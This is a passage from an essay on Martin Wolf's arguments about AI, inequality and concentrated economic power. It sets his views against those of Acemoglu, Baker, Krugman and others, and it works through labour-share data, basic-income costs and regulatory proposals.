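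Wolf does share the book's concern with power. William Janeway, writing for Project Syndicate in August 2023, grouped the book with several others, including Wolf's *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*, that describe how concentrated wealth comes to influence and even dominate politics. In 2014, Wolf wrote that institutions, not technology, dictate who gains, which is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's view.

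But he was much less hopeful about steering the technology itself. In his May 2023 column he mentioned Acemoglu's argument that we need to understand AI's harms before letting it loose. He concluded that the "AI revolution will roll on", because its effects were too complex to work out, people would never agree on what to favour or prevent, and a few cautious countries could not stop the rest.

Wolf's point about other countries is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against a subsidy, since Britain could pay for AI tools that help nurses whether or not China did the same. His point about complexity is harder to answer and is much the same as Smith's. It doesn't contradict what Wolf wrote in 2014, because a government that can't direct an invention may still be able to tax the people who profit from it. By June 2026 he was calling on governments to manage the revolution.

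On 12 August 2026, Wolf reviewed Acemoglu's new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, under the headline *Is it too late to save liberal democracy?* MIT News quotes a sentence from the review in which Wolf describes Acemoglu's "working-class liberalism", which includes redistribution, good jobs for everybody and suspicion of excessive power. Wolf does not endorse these ideas in that sentence.

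### Rules that enrich the rich

Dean Baker, reviewing *Power and Progress* for the Washington think tank CEPR, agreed that the gains from technology depend on political struggle. But he objected that Acemoglu and Johnson, who discuss at length how workers can win a share, treat the flow of income to the top as if the market and technology had produced it naturally.

Baker thinks governments produced much of it. He most often criticises patents and copyright. The US government paid Moderna to develop a Covid vaccine and then let the company control it, which created five billionaires. He argued that highly paid professions are protected too. American patients could consult doctors in India by video, who are paid a tenth as much as American doctors, but the American profession's political power prevents this, whereas factory workers had to compete with cheap foreign labour. He also cited finance,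 where large banks benefit from the expectation that the state will rescue them. Johnson has written extensively about that industry's abuses, and Baker was surprised that the book mentions them only in passing.

Baker may overstate the omission, since the book does propose breaking up big technology companies. He also admits that weaker patents might mean less innovation, and he doesn't estimate how much they would reduce inequality. Still, his argument matters for AI because it suggests that governments could reduce inequality by cutting the monopoly profits their own laws create, without having to predict which inventions will help workers. In 2014, nine years before Baker's review, Wolf had listed rent from intellectual property among the possible causes of inequality.

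## Who receives the gains, and what Wolf proposes

Building the most advanced AI costs enormous sums, and in June 2025 most of the companies with the money and expertise to do it were established technology firms. Wolf told Krugman that some of them therefore seemed very well placed to extend their reach. If AI pays off, the profits go to their shareholders, who can protect them by spending some of the money on politics. He thought politics was becoming "a plutocratic sport", at least in the United States.

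Wolf has warned of techno-feudalism since 2014, usually as a possibility. In May 2023 he wrote that AI might bring "more powerful monopolies and plutocrats", and in January 2025 he wrote that the outcome would depend on how society responded. He was blunter in the Financial Times on 17 June 2026, writing that there was a good chance of an "extraordinary concentration" of economic and therefore political power, and that an autocratic overthrow of democracy was already happening.

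An industry doesn't have to be useful to gain this kind of influence. Krugman said that cryptocurrency companies had apparently provided about 40 per cent of corporate spending on the recent US election, although he was certain that crypto had no economic benefit. AI companies could likewise become politically powerful without any productivity boom, as long as investors keep funding them.

### Monopoly or just money

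Krugman agreed that technology had created immense fortunes, but he wasn't sure AI would add to them. He attributed them mainly to network externalities, where people use a product because everyone else does. He still did a lot of work in Excel, for example, because everybody knows how to use it. A better rival struggles to break into such a market. AI might strengthen established sellers' advantages or help smaller ones compete, and he didn't think anyone had worked out which.

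A chatbot probably benefits less from network externalities than Amazon does, since it can answer a question just as well if nobody else in the office uses it. But it needs huge data centres and a lot of power. Krugman suggested that AI might therefore favour investors with plenty of money more than companies with a technological lead. This affects how long high profits last. A monopolist can keep its prices high, but if three companies with equally good models compete for the same customers, each can win business by cutting prices, until all of them earn only an ordinary return on their data centres.

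Wolf brought up DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose sudden emergence suggested that bigger AI companies might not always have the advantage. In January 2025 he had concluded from it that knowledge spreads and that no country would monopolise the technology. DeepSeek is good evidence against lasting monopoly profits, but weaker evidence against concentrated wealth, because the same rich investors can own shares in all the competing companies. The American industry offered mixed evidence too. OpenAI was a newcomer but had links to Microsoft, while Apple, long the most valuable technology company, hardly seemed to matter in AI.

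By 2026 Krugman was writing more about who owns capital. Krugman (2026), in *The New Inequality*, argued that inequality rose between about 1980 and 2000 mainly because educated people earned more, and since then mainly because of a small group that lives off its assets. His view of AI kept changing. In June, Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, was somewhat less pessimistic than a few months earlier, or at least more sceptical of the extreme scenarios. But in October he expected the boom in data centres, which employ few people, to make the labour share fall even faster and push the country further into oligarchy.

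Suppose an economy produces £100, of which £60 goes to workers and £40 to owners of capital. The richest 1 per cent receive 5 per cent of all wages and half of all capital income, for a total of £23. If the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, their income rises to £27.50 and everyone else's falls from £77 to £72.50. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, the shift would leave ordinary households no worse off, because their extra capital income would make up for their lost wages.

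### How far the labour share has fallen

Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the labour share in American businesses outside farming was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 per cent, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

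Another measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all the income produced in the country. By this measure, workers received 49.6 per cent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half.

Most of the decline in the US labour share came before generative AI. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). For most of the period since 2010 it has been about seven points or more below that level, and the latest figure is only one point below the bottom of the usual range. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker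 unions and globalisation, among other things. AI can explain only a little of the decline so far, unless the share would otherwise have recovered.

Simple arithmetic shows that automation isn't the only way to lower the labour share:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (price × output per hour)

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay including benefits rose 4.5 per cent and output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, so labour costs per unit of output rose 2.4 per cent. Labour's share still fell to a record low, so businesses must have raised their prices by more than 2.4 per cent. Companies with more power over their customers can therefore reduce labour's share by raising prices, without replacing any workers.

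The same figures are also less gloomy than the wage data from August, partly because they include benefits as well as wages. Hourly compensation for workers as a group rose 1.0 per cent over the year after inflation, about half as much as productivity.

### The remedies of 2014

On 17 June 2026 Wolf concluded that "a good part of the increased income and wealth must be shared", but he named no tax or payment. He had been more specific in February 2014 in *Enslave the robots and free the poor*, which The Irish Times reprinted. He suggested a basic income, a regular state payment to every adult, whether or not they work. He also suggested that the state fund education and training at any stage of life.

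Wolf didn't expect education alone to solve the problem. Nobody knows which skills employers will want in thirty years, and if Frey and Osborne were right about the jobs at risk, it might already be too late for almost anyone much over 18. He thought demand for creative and high-level work was highly unlikely to grow enough, and even if it did, he considered it a fantasy that everyone could do such work. But paid training and a basic income complement each other, since a 45-year-old clerk can retrain only if she has something to live on.

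Wolf would raise the money from taxes on pollution and on economic rent, including rent from land and "above all, intellectual property". Economists like such taxes because they do little harm. A pollution tax discourages something harmful, and a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

Income from intellectual property is harder to tax. Suppose a company spends £100 million on a program that has a one-in-ten chance of earning £1 billion. If it succeeds, nearly all the income looks like rent. But the expected income was only £100 million, just enough to justify the gamble, so a tax of half the income would have stopped the company from trying. A government taxing the successful companies would have to allow for the nine in ten that fail.

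Wolf also suggested that the state could take an automatic share of the income from the intellectual property it protects. He argued that property rights are a social creation, so society can reconsider who benefits from them. His proposal would leave patents and copyright in place, whereas Dean Baker would weaken them to reduce the rents they generate.

The tax campaigner Richard Murphy welcomed the column on his blog, Tax Research UK, but found Wolf rather vague about how to do this. He pointed out that Google was moving such income through Ireland to Bermuda. A state share would raise little if companies could record the income abroad. The state could avoid part of this problem by owning shares in the companies, because a shareholder has a claim on a company's profits wherever it records them.

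AI also makes it less certain that intellectual property is the right thing to tax. If Krugman is right that AI mainly rewards investment in physical capital, much of the income will go to the owners of data centres, chips and power stations. If competitors like DeepSeek keep copying the best models, the software may earn little rent to tax.

The 2014 column also recommended that people accept more leisure. Wolf argued that the rich had long lived idly off the labour of the masses, and that machines could let many more people live idly without exploiting anyone. He also wanted demand to grow as fast as the economy's capacity to produce. To illustrate the danger of demand falling short, he repeated a story that Walter Reuther, the head of the US car workers' union, told in 1955 about visiting a new automated Ford plant. His host asked how he would collect union dues from the robots, and Reuther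 asked how Ford would get them to buy cars. Wolf admitted that governments had failed to create enough demand in the previous seven years, so he couldn't be sure they would do better.

### What a basic income would cost

Wolf didn't estimate the cost of his basic income proposal. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so $1,000 a month for each of them would cost about $3.24 trillion a year, or around 10 per cent of GDP.

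Corporate profits are one obvious place to look for the money. They rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 per cent, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Crosby, which implies an annual rate of about $4.9 trillion. The country also emits roughly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If nobody polluted less or moved profits abroad in response, two fairly large new taxes would raise these amounts:

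| | Total per year | Per adult per month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the basic income | $3,240 billion | $1,000 |
| Carbon tax of $50 a tonne | $250 billion | $77 |
| Extra 10-point tax on all corporate profits | $490 billion | $151 |
| Still to find | $2,500 billion | $772 |

Land taxes could cover some of the rest, but raising $2.5 trillion from them would be hard. Even taking back everything workers have lost since 2000 would not be enough. The labour share of nonfarm business output has fallen by about 11 percentage points, and these businesses produce 76 per cent of GDP, so the loss is about 8 per cent of GDP.

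The gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would both receive the payment and pay towards it. Suppose three adults each get $12,000 a year, and the government funds this by raising the middle earner's taxes by $12,000 and the richest person's by $24,000. The programme costs $36,000, but only $12,000 moves from the richest person to the poorest. The government could also cut some existing benefits to help fund the payments, but a poor household that lost more in benefits than it gained would be worse off.

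Whether AI could pay for a basic income depends on the forecast. If the Goldman Sachs figures Wolf used in 2023 came true and employment stayed the same, output would be about 16 per cent higher after ten years than otherwise, and the basic income would take up nearly two-thirds of the gain. Even if the state took the whole gain of 0.55 per cent over ten years that Acemoglu estimates, it would pay for only about $54 a month per adult, before counting any extra investment.

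The payment would also do little for many of the people Wolf worries about. A legal assistant who lost a $50,000 salary would get back less than a quarter of it. A basic income could keep her out of destitution, but probably wouldn't prevent the loss of status and the political anger he fears.

### Would consumers get most of the gains anyway?

*On the rise of the robots*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, replied to Wolf's column that such taxes would be unnecessary. It cited an unnamed paper that found that consumers receive 97 per cent of the value of new technology and entrepreneurs only 3 per cent. It asked why anyone would want to tax the people who bring us such benefits and keep so little of them.

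Even if the figures are right, inequality could rise a lot. If a new technology creates $1 trillion of value a year, 97 per cent of it comes to about $3,600 for each American adult. The remaining $30 billion would give 1,000 owners $30 million each. The $3,600 is also an average that includes people who lose their jobs, and lower legal fees would not make up for a legal assistant's lost salary. The split depends on competition, because prices fall when rivals copy an invention but can stay high when they can't.

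The think tank also expected robots to become so cheap that everyone would own one, and compared them with the 3D printers people use in their sheds. DeepSeek gives this some support, but individuals can't build their own large data centres.

Its next argument was that capital loses value as it becomes more abundant. That may be true of each machine, but owners can still earn more in total. If the income from each robot halves while the number of robots quadruples, the owners' combined income from robots doubles.

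The last argument, about farming, arguably supports Wolf. When farms mechanised in the 1920s and 1930s, the price of land fell sharply, so owning part of a more productive industry didn't guarantee a fortune. The Great Depression makes this a poor test, but the idea that gains go to whoever owns what remains scarce is sound. If thinking becomes cheap, the scarce thing might be land or electricity, and Wolf already wanted to tax land. The Adam Smith Institute was attacking heavy taxes on all capital, whereas Wolf had proposed taxing pollution and rents.

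### The proposals of 2026

Most of the detail in Wolf's June 2026 columns concerned control of the technology, but some of those controls would affect jobs. He wanted owners, managers and officials to face civil and criminal penalties for damage done by AI. If a law firm's partners faced penalties for an AI's mistakes, the firm would have a reason to keep people to check the AI's work.

He also wanted developers to test AI before release, as drug companies test medicines. This might protect the public but could concentrate wealth further, because a giant company can afford years of tests more easily than a newcomer.

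Wolf thought the rules had to be global because companies compete across borders, ideally with the United States and China at the centre. In his 10 June column, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), reprinted in The Irish Times, he proposed a kind of AI disarmament treaty between the two countries. In the Portuguese translation, *Por que o mundo precisa regulamentar a IA* (2026), he also predicts that attempts at regulation will in all probability fail.

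By 21 September, when The Irish Times published *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), he favoured slowing innovation itself, which would be hard practically and politically. In May 2023 he had written that no group of countries could stop the rest. He now thinks it is right to try, though he may still doubt that a slowdown will happen.

Slower change could help workers even if AI eventually does the same jobs. In an occupation of 1,000 people where 30 retire each year, employers can cut 3 per cent of the jobs annually without dismissing anyone. If they cut 10 per cent in the first year, they have to dismiss 70 people. But slow change hurts young people, because older workers keep their jobs only if firms stop hiring. Someone has to pay for young people's training or give them an income too.

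By June 2026 the idea of sharing AI's riches was catching on with people as different as Donald Trump and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Different ways of sharing them help different people. Noah Smith's wage subsidy helps those who still have jobs. Baker's weaker patents help customers by lowering prices. A public stake in AI companies pays everyone, but only if the government picks companies that do well. The stake would also have to be very large. Jensen Huang's stake of nearly 4 per cent in the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $175 billion in June, and a public stake of the same size would come to about $650 per American adult, less than one month of the basic income above.

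*How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, an article on FT中文网, the Financial Times' Chinese site, proposes passing laws now to take effect automatically once AI has changed society by a set amount. For example, one set of laws might start if job losses mounted. This fits Wolf's demand that governments prepare before they know how large the shock will be, and it would make it harder for newly rich AI owners to block the laws later.

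The difficulty is choosing the trigger. A law tied to unemployment would have done nothing in August 2026, when the rate was 4.1 per cent, although firms had already cut back on hiring young people for exposed jobs. If the trigger were a labour share below 53 per cent, the law might have taken effect by mistake. In September, Crosby reported an official figure of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, but after the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its data, no quarter since 1947 was below 53.0.
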